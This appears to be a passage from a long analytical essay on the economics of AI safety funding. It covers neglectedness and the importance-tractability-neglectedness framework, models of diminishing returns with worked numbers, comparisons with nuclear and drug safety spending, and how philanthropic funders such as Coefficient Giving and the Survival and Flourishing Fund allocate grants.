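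He relied less on the numbers than on his reading of the research. Companies aligned their models using human supervision, which he expected to fail once people could no longer judge the models' work. Some researchers were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models, and he thought interpretability research was unlikely to produce results in time. He called for billion-dollar efforts on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Slow progress so far didn't discourage him, because so few people had tried. He used the ratio to correct a common impression among outsiders that plenty of experts already had the problem under control. The ratio is good evidence that this impression was wrong, even if the true figure was 100 to one.

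### Reactors and medicines

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has compared AI with nuclear power. In 程's *专访张宏江* (2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he recalled a Berkeley professor asking people at an AI safety meeting what share of research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. The reporter guessed 95%, which should not be treated as a statistic. Zhang replied that such plants must not have accidents, since Chernobyl alone had caused decades of disaster, and said that funding for AI safety research was far from sufficient.

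Published figures for nuclear power are much lower, though they measure running costs rather than research spending. American Action Forum's *Nuclear Regulatory Costs* (2017) puts the cost of regulation at about $63 million a year for a US plant: $8.6 million in compliance costs, $22 million in fees to the regulator and $32.7 million in liabilities. The industry's average generating cost was $31.76 per megawatt-hour in 2023, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025). At that rate, a one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time costs about $250 million a year. The $63 million would be about a quarter of the generating cost at a plant with one such reactor, or about an eighth at a plant with two.

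These percentages are rough because the two sources cover different years and different costs. The liabilities are mostly for dismantling plants and disposing of spent fuel, which operators would have to pay for even if their plants never came close to an accident. But the $63 million leaves out the cost of safety features built into the plant, such as the containment building around the reactor.

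Drug development has better figures, but they don't list safety spending separately either. PhRMA (2022), the American drug industry's trade association, reported its members' 2021 research spending by stage.

| Stage | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing in humans | $15.1 billion | 14.7% |
| Phase I trials | $9.2 billion | 9.0% |
| Phase II trials | $11.8 billion | 11.5% |
| Phase III trials | $29.4 billion | 28.7% |
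| Approval | $5.0 billion | 4.9% |
| Phase IV (after the drug goes on sale) | $13.2 billion | 12.9% |
| Uncategorised | $18.6 billion | 18.2% |

Phase I trials mainly check whether a drug is safe and at what dose. Later trials also test whether it works. PhRMA (2005) defines the stages by when they begin and end, not by what they test. Counting only Phase I as safety work gives 9%, while counting all human trials and the approval process gives 67%. Even the lower figure is 30 times the 0.3% implied by Aschenbrenner's ratio, and counting errors alone probably don't explain the gap. But the drug figures measure spending, while Aschenbrenner's ratio counts people, and a drug company cannot sell a product without the trials.

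In mature fields, safety is often part of the ordinary work. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has pointed out that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Nobody could say what share of a bridge's cost is for safety. As AI developers build safety into ordinary engineering, outsiders will learn less about how much safety work is being done by counting the people with "safety" in their job title.

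### What a ratio leaves out

The gap looks even more extreme in money than in people. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to put more than $720 billion into capital spending in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). That is roughly 700 times what safety nonprofits probably spent that year. But the $720 billion mainly buys buildings, chips and power, much of it to serve customers. If chips doubled in price and the companies bought the same number, the ratio would look far worse even if the amount of safety work stayed the same.

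The ratio also leaves out safety research inside the companies. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If 5% of that went to safety research, the share Gan assumes in his models, that would be nearly $450 million, almost as much as all safety nonprofits probably spent in those six months. The 5% is not Anthropic's own figure, but including this one company's internal research could nearly double the safety spending in the comparison.

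Reactor operators and drug companies also spend as much as they do largely because the law requires it. Their ratios reflect what regulators have demanded, which may be too little or too much. American Action Forum thinks the regulatory burden on nuclear power is too heavy and that it has kept newer, safer plants from being built. The companies pay most of these costs and pass them on to customers. At most, the comparison supports making AI developers pay for more safety work, rather than asking donors for larger grants.

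Nuclear regulators themselves don't aim for a ratio. One rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers equipment that reduces radioactive releases from reactors. The operator adds equipment in order of how much it reduces the public's radiation dose per dollar, for as long as the benefit justifies the cost. The rule values each man-rem avoided at $1,000. A man-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over the people exposed. A $50,000 filter that would spare people living within 50 miles a total of 100 man-rem costs $500 per man-rem, so the operator has to install it. If a second filter at the same price would spare them only another 10, it costs $5,000 per man-rem and the operator can leave it out.

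A plant that follows this rule might spend 2% of its budget on such equipment or 20%, and either could be right. The rule works because engineers can estimate the dose that each filter prevents. Funders of AI safety have no such measure, so they have to judge the value of the next dollar from rougher evidence.

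## Neglectedness and the return on the next dollar

Arguments about the value of another dollar for AI safety usually start from how little money the field has. Neglectedness is this shortage of resources, used as a sign of how much additional funding would achieve. How far a donor should trust that sign depends on how results change with spending, which nobody has observed for AI safety.

### The formula

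Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability, neglectedness framework in about 2013, at the project that later became Coefficient Giving, according to *ITN framework*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources.) In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave it a quantitative form, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted. It multiplies three factors:

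The good done per extra dollar is the product of three ratios: (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

These are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. If a problem already gets *R* dollars, one more raises its resources by a fraction 1/*R*, so neglectedness is one over current spending.

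Suppose that curing a disease would save a million lives, and that a 1% increase in funding would solve 0.1% of the problem, saving 1,000 lives. If current funding is $100 million, that increase costs $1 million, or $1,000 per life saved. If current funding is $1 billion, it costs $10 million, or $10,000 per life saved.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much good. A problem that has $100 million a year or 1,000 full-time staff scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that has $1 billion or 10,000 staff scores 4. The AI safety field scores about 6 by its staff and 4 by its money, because the scale assumes about $100,000 per worker and the field had several times that in 2025. 80,000 Hours recommends using the lower score when the two differ.

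An early count put the field's total funding at about $9 million, which would score 8 for neglectedness. At $1 billion a year, the next dollar should do about a hundredth as much good as it did then, if the other two factors haven't changed. They almost certainly have, since AI is far more capable now and researchers can test their ideas on real systems. Still, anyone repeating an argument based on the $9 million figure needs to redo the calculation.

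Because its units cancel, the formula holds for every problem, whatever the returns look like. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the framework, says one could just as well divide and multiply by the number of dragons in Westeros. It also points out that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody works on, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours partly avoids this by assuming that any problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Splitting the calculation into three factors can still help if people find each factor easier to judge than the whole. For example, few people have any sense of what $1,000 would do for AI safety, but some are willing to guess what doubling the field would do.

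The formula is a reason to prefer small fields only if tractability stays roughly the same as spending grows. If *P*(*R*) is the share of the problem solved when spending is *R*, tractability is *R* × *P*′(*R*). Tractability is constant only when *P* rises with the logarithm of *R*, so that each doubling of spending solves the same additional share. A donor who looks up a field's budget and treats its tractability as fixed is therefore assuming logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing.

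### Why each doubling might achieve the same

Cotton-Barratt defended this assumption for fields made up of many separate problems. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable to solve. The cheapest ten would cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore solves about ten more problems.

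The argument holds only if the difficulty of the problems varies fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly linked to how much their solutions are worth. It also does not apply to fields where one discovery matters far more than all the others, because returns would jump when somebody made that discovery.

Cotton-Barratt found roughly logarithmic returns whether researchers always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost or know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In one of his spreadsheet examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were exactly logarithmic, doubling total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the marginal return. When everyone works on everything, it falls by a factor of only about 1.4, because the effort is spread over fewer remaining problems.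 With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. He doubted that the slower decline was realistic, since work in most fields raises more questions than it answers.

AI safety may be more like one large problem than a hundred small ones. *Against neglectedness* cites it as an example of a problem where work has value only once the solution is complete, because an AI system with almost the right goals might still be disastrous. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work, every hour of that work is equally necessary, so the easy parts are worth no more than the hard ones.

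An earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project offers a partial answer. Even with an all-or-nothing problem, a funder who doesn't know how hard it is can expect diminishing returns. Suppose the solution costs somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. If *x* and *y* are the lower and upper limits, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

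ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*).

The chance that the problem has been solved by the time total spending reaches $1 billion is one in three. If it is still unsolved then, the next $10 million has about a 0.22% chance of solving it. If it is still unsolved at $10 billion, the chance for the next $10 million falls to about 0.04%.

This model is for problems we know little about, so knowing more about a problem can overturn its estimate. In early 2020, nobody had spent anything on a Covid-19 vaccine, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because no one could have made and delivered billions of doses for that sum. Some problems can't be solved with any amount of money. Cotton-Barratt himself warned that the logarithmic rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

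### A field that spends $1 billion a year

A logarithmic curve needs a small adjustment at the bottom, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Let the good done by a year's spending *x* be

*B*(*x*) = *k* ln(1 + *x*/*c*),

where *k* sets the overall scale of the benefit and *c* determines how soon returns start to fall. When spending reaches *c*, the next dollar achieves half as much as the very first. The marginal return is *k*/(*c* + *x*) and the average return is *B*(*x*)/*x*.

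If *x* is $1 billion, roughly what safety nonprofits spend in a year, and *c* is $62.5 million, then *x*/*c* is 16 and the total benefit is *k* ln 17, or 2.83*k*. The average return is 2.83*k* per billion dollars, and the marginal return is *k* ÷ 1.0625, or 0.94*k* per billion. The average dollar spent has therefore done about three times as much good as the next one will.

If spending doubles to $2 billion, the marginal return falls to *k* ÷ 2.0625, which is 52% of its value at $1 billion. The second billion as a whole achieves 23% as much as the first.

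These figures are close to a 2026 estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies priorities for donors concerned about the long-term future. He thought good opportunities remained but were several times worse than the field's average spending, and that doubling the spending would cut marginal effectiveness by about another half. He reasoned that the best people and organisations already have funding, and that the first hundred researchers take on more important problems than the last hundred, even if all are equally skilled.

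His figures are judgements, not measurements, and their agreement with the curve is not evidence for either the figures or the curve. The value of *c* above was chosen to make the ratio about three. With *c* = $7 million, the ratio would be about five, which also counts as "several". The halving is even weaker evidence about *c*, because any logarithmic curve gives roughly that result once spending is much larger than *c*.

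Stein-Perlman has also valued a year of the AI safety nonprofit ecosystem at about 50 billion marginal dollars. With spending of about $1 billion, the average dollar would then be worth about 50 marginal dollars, not three. No plausible logarithmic curve produces such a gap, since *c* would have to be far less than a cent. The two estimates may measure different things. He gave the larger one while estimating the dollar value of a good researcher's labour ($10 million a year for someone who contributes 1/5,000 of the total). The ecosystem's value includes the talent and commitment of people who might have done much of the work for less, so dividing it by the budget overstates what the money bought.

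The difference between the average dollar and the next one can change where a donor should give. Suppose the average dollar in AI safety has done 30 times as much good as a dollar given to the donor's best alternative. If the next dollar does a third as much good as the average, it still does ten times as much as the alternative. If it does one-fiftieth as much as the average, it does only 0.6 times as much as the alternative, and the donor should give elsewhere.

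### If the curve has another shape

The table compares the logarithmic example with three other curves, all starting from $1 billion a year. The last column gives the level of spending at which the next dollar would do only as much good as the best alternative, assuming it now does ten times as much.

| Good done by spending *x* | Average return ÷ marginal return | Marginal return after doubling | Spending at which marginal return is a tenth of today's |
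|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *x* | 2.0 | 0.71 of today's | $100 billion |
| Logarithmic, *c* = $62.5 million | 3.0 | 0.52 of today's | $10.6 billion |
| Levelling off: *x* ÷ (*x* + $500 million) | 3.0 | 0.36 of today's | $4.2 billion |
| S-shaped: *x*² ÷ (*x*² + ($3 billion)²) | 0.6 | 1.18 times today's | $9.4 billion |

The logarithmic and levelling-off curves have the same ratio of average to marginal return today, so a donor who knew only that ratio could not tell them apart. But the logarithmic curve leaves room for two and a half times as much spending. Returns would fall faster than logarithmically if the field had a limited stock of useful projects. On the levelling-off curve in the table, the first billion has already achieved two-thirds of all that money could ever achieve.

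On the S-shaped curve, each dollar does more good than the last until spending reaches about $1.7 billion, so up to that point, having less funding makes the next dollar less useful. Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most real returns follow such a curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a levelling off. His example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, though solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. This shows that a well-funded field can still have plenty left to do, but not that the next billion dollars will achieve more than the last.

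Increasing returns are more plausible in a field that hardly exists. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), the animal welfare researcher saulius describes looking into baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes. Seemingly no one worked on these subjects, which he first saw as an advantage and later as a disadvantage too. A newcomer has no earlier work to build on and has to set up the field before getting any results. If shared software, data and training for a new line of research cost $20 million, a lone $5 million grant may achieve little unless it leads others to pay the rest.

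80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales, but it isn't sure even of that, because the first work on a problem also shows whether the problem is worth pursuing. It thinks increasing returns are more common within an organisation than across a whole problem. For example, a group of two that hires its first engineer may be able to run experiments it couldn't run before.

The AI safety field as a whole has probably passed this stage, since it has more than a thousand people, established research groups and programmes that train newcomers. Some parts of the field may not have passed it, such as work on dangers from AI systems interacting with each other, on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. A researcher starting on such a subject might face many of the difficulties that saulius describes, so returns could still be increasing there.

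### When neglect is a bad sign

A problem may be neglected because people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think it too hard. Richard Hamming recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because they had no way to begin, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money.

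Neglect is therefore better evidence of a high return on the next dollar when it has a cause unrelated to the difficulty of the research. AI safety has at least one such cause, because AI companies have only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, and that would keep spending low even if the research were easy. But the research may also be hard, and some people who have worked on the core of the alignment problem for years say they see no promising way to attack it.

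*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that diminishing returns alone do not make the smaller field the better choice either. Two fields can both have diminishing returns while one has far better opportunities at every level of spending. If both have logarithmic returns and one has 100 times the other's budget, the next dollar still does more good in the larger field when doubling its budget achieves more than 100 times as much as doubling the smaller field's.

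Supporters of the framework often reply that tractability rarely differs that much. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, a funder would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the money, to solve the same 10%. Most solvable problems seem easier than that. Doubling the resources for a problem ten times more tractable than usual would solve it completely, and such problems are rare. Supporters conclude that tractability seldom varies by more than a factor of 100, so a problem's ranking depends mostly on its importance and neglectedness.

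*ITN 201* (2025), by Lizka, shows how this rule of thumb can go wrong, using the example of a grant to vaccinate 100 people who are easy to reach. If we redefine the problem to include 100,000 others in a war zone whom the grant can't reach, importance rises about a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the same grant now looks ten times better.

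It is easy to inflate importance in the same way with AI. A donor might fund a study of deceptive chatbots but measure importance by the value of the whole future going well. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the danger from rogue AI systems close to zero. If research could remove at most 30% of the danger, the importance factor should count only that 30%, unless the tractability estimate already accounts for that limit.

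Whether a cause seems neglected also depends on what it is compared with. *Everything is neglected* points out that nearly every cause gets less than it "should" when total giving is fixed, and suggests comparing a cause with the others a donor is choosing between. By that test, the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend on data centres reveal little about whether AI safety is neglected, since few donors are deciding whether to build a data centre.

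### Growth that raises returns

Some contributions to a field create opportunities for others, but judging a field by its neglectedness means counting them all as competition for the same opportunities. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) argues that effective altruists dismiss popular causes too readily and ignore places where large-scale change is already under way and extra support could speed it up. In AI safety, a public campaign might make legislators willing to meet experts they previously ignored. The experts' work would then achieve more, even though the field had become less neglected.

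Groundwork can have a similar effect. *Against neglectedness* notes that researchers may have to do a lot of work to find out which projects are promising. A reliable test for deception would make hundreds of later experiments worth running. AI systems that can do safety research might let donors buy labour that no fellowship could supply. Work on two problems can also be complementary. If a safe system needs both the right goals and resistance to tampering, solving one is worth much more once somebody has solved the other.

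People and money are complements too. In the discussion under *Against neglectedness*, a reply on behalf of 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as

√(funding × talent).

If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, effective resources double, and one more researcher adds twice as much to them as before. But if the good done rises with the logarithm of effective resources, each unit added is now worth half as much, so the value of the next researcher doesn't change. Extra funding makes the next researcher more valuable only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, or if money is a poorer substitute for people than this formula assumes. When leaders of the field described talent as the binding constraint at the meeting in early 2026, they were in effect saying that money is a poor substitute for people.

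The same formula gives a different result for the next dollar. With logarithmic returns, quadrupling the field's funding cuts the value of an additional dollar to a quarter. The field can therefore become less neglected for donors while remaining just as neglected for researchers.

### Counting the people who don't call it safety

Measuring the field's current resources requires deciding whose work counts. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about 2020, the usual counts missed most of the relevant people because they left out academics working on related subjects. One such subject is transparency, or understanding what happens inside a model, which helps with ordinary products and might help to control much more powerful systems. Another is robustness, which means that a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile.

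The argument started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and applied a filter:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

Here *C* is the share of academic AI work that goes to capabilities and *S* is the share that goes to the safety of present systems. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that also helps with present-day safety, and *SL* is the part of present-day safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. To be cautious, the author treated adjacent academic work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem. Even so, the academic contribution came out at the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's.

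This example uses invented values to show how the method works: 90,000 academics, *C* = 90%, *CS* = 5%, *S* = 2% and *SL* = 10%. The relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 people. After the 80% discount, they equal about 117 dedicated researchers. A review of the dedicated field's work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so including the academics would roughly double the field and halve the neglectedness factor.

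The neglectedness estimate depends largely on how much to discount the work of academics who don't have the long-term danger in mind. One reader thought the discount might be as low as 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. At 10%, the 585 academics count as 527 researchers and lower the neglectedness factor by more than 80%, while at 98% they count as 12 and lower it by about 10%.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued for a larger discount than 80%. He thought alignment probably requires focused attention, and that people with other goals will seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If so, the wider count lowers neglectedness by 30%, which would hardly change anyone's priorities. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the original argument was roughly right about the relative contributions.

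Others objected that much mainstream work also makes AI more capable, so its net effect on safety is unclear. A practitioner who deploys AI in hospital radiology agreed that companies have strong commercial reasons to make models robust. But he or she judged that more than 90% of research on explaining models' decisions did little to show how the models work inside. The author had looked, though not systematically, for useful academic contributions and found nine over two decades. Nobody in the exchange had measured the value of either group's work.

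Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that most causes also benefit from outside work. Biomedical research helps with ageing, and the academic study of animals helps animal welfare campaigners. Counting this work makes AI safety a worse choice only if AI safety gains more from it than competing causes do. Todd thought that was probably true compared with climate change, which already has a large dedicated effort, but perhaps not compared with other very small fields.

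A funder can also leave the academics out of the count if the estimate of tractability accounts for them, which is the approach 80,000 Hours recommends. Doubling the 110 dedicated researchers in the example would raise effective effort by only 48%, because the academics' contribution would stay the same. If doubling all the effort would solve 10% of the problem, doubling the dedicated part would solve about 6%. Lizka warns against counting only the dedicated researchers and still assuming that doubling them would solve the full 10%.

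The argument for a wider count has probably become stronger since 2020, because the companies' own safety teams have grown. If Anthropic gives 5% of its computing to safety research, as supposed earlier, adding that research alone to the count would cut the neglectedness factor almost in half. But Delaney and colleagues found that company teams spread their work unevenly across the field. A donor who funds better ways to train models on human judgements would be entering a much more crowded area than one who funds work on interacting AI systems, though the nonprofit figures don't include that crowding.

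## How funders use neglectedness to set priorities

Most donors start from somebody else's ranking of causes, and few estimate for themselves how returns change as a cause gets more money. Large funders divide their money among the causes they have chosen, then judge each grant against a funding bar, the lowest expected return at which they will still make a grant. Neglectedness affects every stage, but it deserves much less weight in 2026 than when the AI safety field had $9 million a year in funding.

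### Scoring a cause

On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem scores 16 for importance if solving it would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and 4 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. If both were true of AI, a field with $10 million a year would score 8 for neglectedness and 28 in total, which the charity equates to a 0.001% cut in existential risk for each extra person working on the problem. With $1 billion a year, the total would be 24 and the cut 0.00001%.

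80,000 Hours needs a difference of at least 4 points between two problems' total scores to be reasonably confident that one is a higher priority than the other. Growth in funding has lowered AI safety's total by 4 points, unless the research has also become more tractable.

Benjamin Todd gives spending figures for several other causes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. The table puts them on the charity's scale, next to the $1 billion that AI safety nonprofits probably spent in 2026.

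| Cause | Philanthropic money per year | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $6–10 billion | 2.0–2.4 |
| Pandemic prevention | $1 billion | 4.0 |
| AI safety | about $1 billion | 4.0 |
| Factory farming | $400 million | 4.8 |

By donations alone, AI safety is now about as crowded as pandemic prevention and more crowded than work against factory farming. Climate change is more crowded when public money is included, with total finance of about $1.6 trillion a year.

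AI can still rank first because the ranking depends mostly on importance. When a reader asked why factory farming ranked lower (OmariZi, in *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*), 80,000 Hours replied that it rated the two problems similarly for neglectedness and solvability. It rated the scale of AI alignment 100 to 1,000 times higher, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects. That equals 4 to 6 points, compared with a difference of 0.8 in the table. A donor who gives less weight to the far future could reverse the ranking without changing the neglectedness scores.

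The AI safety field has changed more than 80,000 Hours' descriptions of it. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* reports an estimate of about 400 alignment researchers and says capabilities research gets roughly 1,000 times as much money as safety. The current profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, dates from July 2025 and still includes "neglected and tractable" among its five main claims. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the field in September 2025.

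### One bar for several causes

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises donors including Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* explains how it compares global health grants by converting every benefit into one unit, the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For example, a team developing a cheap scanner for lead in paint asked for $350,000. Coefficient multiplied its estimates of the chances that regulators would approve the scanner, use it and get lead out of paint, and expected about 6,500 units of benefit per dollar. That was above its bar at the time, about 2,000, so it made the grant.

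If one cause has too few grants that meet Coefficient's funding bar and another has more than its budget can cover, Coefficient moves money from the first to the second until the last dollar spent on each does about the same good.

Suppose that two causes have logarithmic returns and that doubling the money for cause A does four times as much good as doubling the money for cause B. Cause B's funding stays fixed at $200 million a year. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to 4 divided by A's annual funding if it goes to A, and to 1 divided by $200 million if it goes to B.

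| Funding for A | Value of A's next dollar, relative to B's | Part of that ratio due to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80 | 20 |
| $50 million | 16 | 4 |
| $200 million | 4 | 1 |
| $800 million | 1 | 0.25 |
| $1.6 billion | 0.5 | 0.125 |

When A has $10 million, a funder could be badly wrong about importance and tractability and still be right to choose A. Even if doubling A did no more good than doubling B, A's next dollar would be worth 20 times as much as B's. When A has $200 million, the two causes are equally neglected, and the choice depends entirely on the estimate that doubling A does four times as much good. The funder should keep choosing A until it has $800 million, four times as much as B. If the true factor is 2, the stopping point is $400 million, and if it is 8, $1.6 billion. As a field grows, a funder therefore learns less from the field's total funding and more from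 working out what another doubling would achieve.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000 to about 1,000. It also raised that year's giving to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell sets its own threshold so that it can fund every programme above that level, and had already lowered the threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Coefficient's new bar is about 4.5 times the same benchmark, so the extra money was meant to bring the two closer.

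GiveWell's programmes got so much funding partly because Coefficient thinks their returns fall more slowly as spending grows than those of its other global health grants. If a funder halves the minimum return it accepts on an extra dollar, the amount worth spending doubles if returns are logarithmic and quadruples if they follow a square root.

Coefficient Giving's bar of 1,000 doesn't cover AI. To put an AI safety grant in the same units, someone would first have to guess how much risk it removes. Alexander Berger wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Coefficient also divides its money among several moral worldviews and only "sometimes" equalises returns across causes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the published bar whether Coefficient's last AI grant does as much good as its last grant for vaccinations.

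### Coefficient Giving's record on AI safety

In autumn 2023, the head of Open Philanthropy's technical safety team wrote that the organization's giving in that area was far from where it should be at equilibrium, presumably meaning that another dollar would have done more good there than elsewhere in its portfolio. The team had recommended about $25 million in grants in 2022 and a similar amount by that point in 2023, and thought that with more staff it could easily at least double that amount.

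Peter Favaloro, who was building a new technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy, later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. But when the organisation tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent grants were ready to fund. Good projects go unfunded when too few people are reading proposals, but a bigger budget alone won't help much if there are few good proposals. Both shortages can exist at once when researchers write proposals only after a funder asks for them.

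In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The call was partly an experiment to measure demand, so applicants had to write only 300 words to start. Partly because of the call, the funder made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. They were worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before.

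This is fairly good evidence that many more projects could clear the funder's bar than its earlier search had found. It is weaker evidence of their quality, since a funder with more money can lower its bar. Good Ventures' assets rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and late 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

Berger's March 2026 letter also gives an example of early funding in a tiny field. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became the MATS fellowship programme. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now has around 100 per cohort. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger picked this example because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the average early grant.

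Berger also thinks comparing grants at the margin has limits. Many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its funding bar, but nobody could have ranked them in advance because staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation. This work takes far more staff time per dollar at the start, so he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Commitments for 2026 were on track to exceed $1 billion, with $352 million made in August alone. Manifund had treated the $1 billion as a budget for all catastrophic risks, but Coefficient's figure excludes its biosecurity grants. Some commitments cover several years, including $68 million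 over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

Coefficient gives two main reasons for moving quickly. It thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and it expects many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it would prefer them to start growing before that money arrives.

According to the same post, staff time is the main obstacle to doing more, and there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down good proposals in favour of its most important bets. This is slightly at odds with its 2025 appeal for more funders, but the appeal was also about reducing the field's dependence on a few donors, and that reason still holds. Another funder with its own staff can judge grants that Coefficient has no time to consider or cannot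 make.

### Gaps left by one large donor

Benjamin Todd made the case for such grants in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (January 2025). He estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. These included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can have experiences, and groups in the rationality community (a movement devoted to clearer reasoning). Todd guessed that many of the groups Good Ventures did not fund, or funded only partly, could reach only about a quarter of the available money. They had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did.

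A donor who gives $1 million to a group that Good Ventures would have funded anyway frees up $1 million for the next grant on Good Ventures' list, so the donor has in effect paid for that grant. If Good Ventures won't fund the group, the donation doesn't free up any of its money, and the donor gets the full benefit of the higher funding bar.

Todd's figures are guesses, though he had just read a large number of applications as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His list also includes groups that went unfunded for different reasons. US foundations are not allowed to give to political campaigns, and a European think tank may refuse American money to protect its independence, but neither reason suggests that the work is poor. Open Philanthropy had judged other groups on the list to be below its funding bar, including most of those working on agent foundations, the mathematical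 theory of goal-directed systems. Todd pointed out that it may have been wrong about some of them, but their lack of money at least partly reflects a judgment of their work.

### Combining judges who disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the donor Jaan Tallinn, accounts for diminishing returns when it allocates grants. For each applicant, every adviser, called a recommender, draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns allocating money according to their curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Tallinn draws similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each recommender.

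Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate between two groups. She thinks the first dollar is worth 10 points at group X and 6 at group Y, and that the value of the next dollar falls by 2 points for every $100,000 a group receives. She should give $250,000 to X and $50,000 to Y, which leaves the next dollar worth 5 points at both. If a colleague has already given X $100,000, she should give $200,000 to X and $100,000 to Y, which leaves the next dollar worth 4 points at both. She doesn't need to score neglectedness separately, because her estimate of the next dollar's value already accounts for what each group has received.

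The method also allows one enthusiastic judge to get a group funded. In the 2025 round, recommenders allocated $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the groups on Todd's list. Nearly all of it came from the three recommenders on a track concerned with freedom. The six on the main track allocated $46,000, and a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves allocated nothing, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Part of that gap may come from the turn-taking, since a group looks less urgent to a recommender once another has funded it. Still, a committee that only averaged its scores would probably reject many of the projects that most experts undervalue, along with many that deserve rejection.

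The fund recommended $34 million in that round, well above the $10–20 million it had expected. About $3.7 million went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two other groups that Todd had named as cut off from Good Ventures. Some was conditional on matching donations from others. Todd had predicted that donors would cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years, and this was a start. But Coefficient's AI commitments have roughly tripled since then, so groups it won't fund may have fallen further behind the rest.

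### Topics, countries and kinds of work

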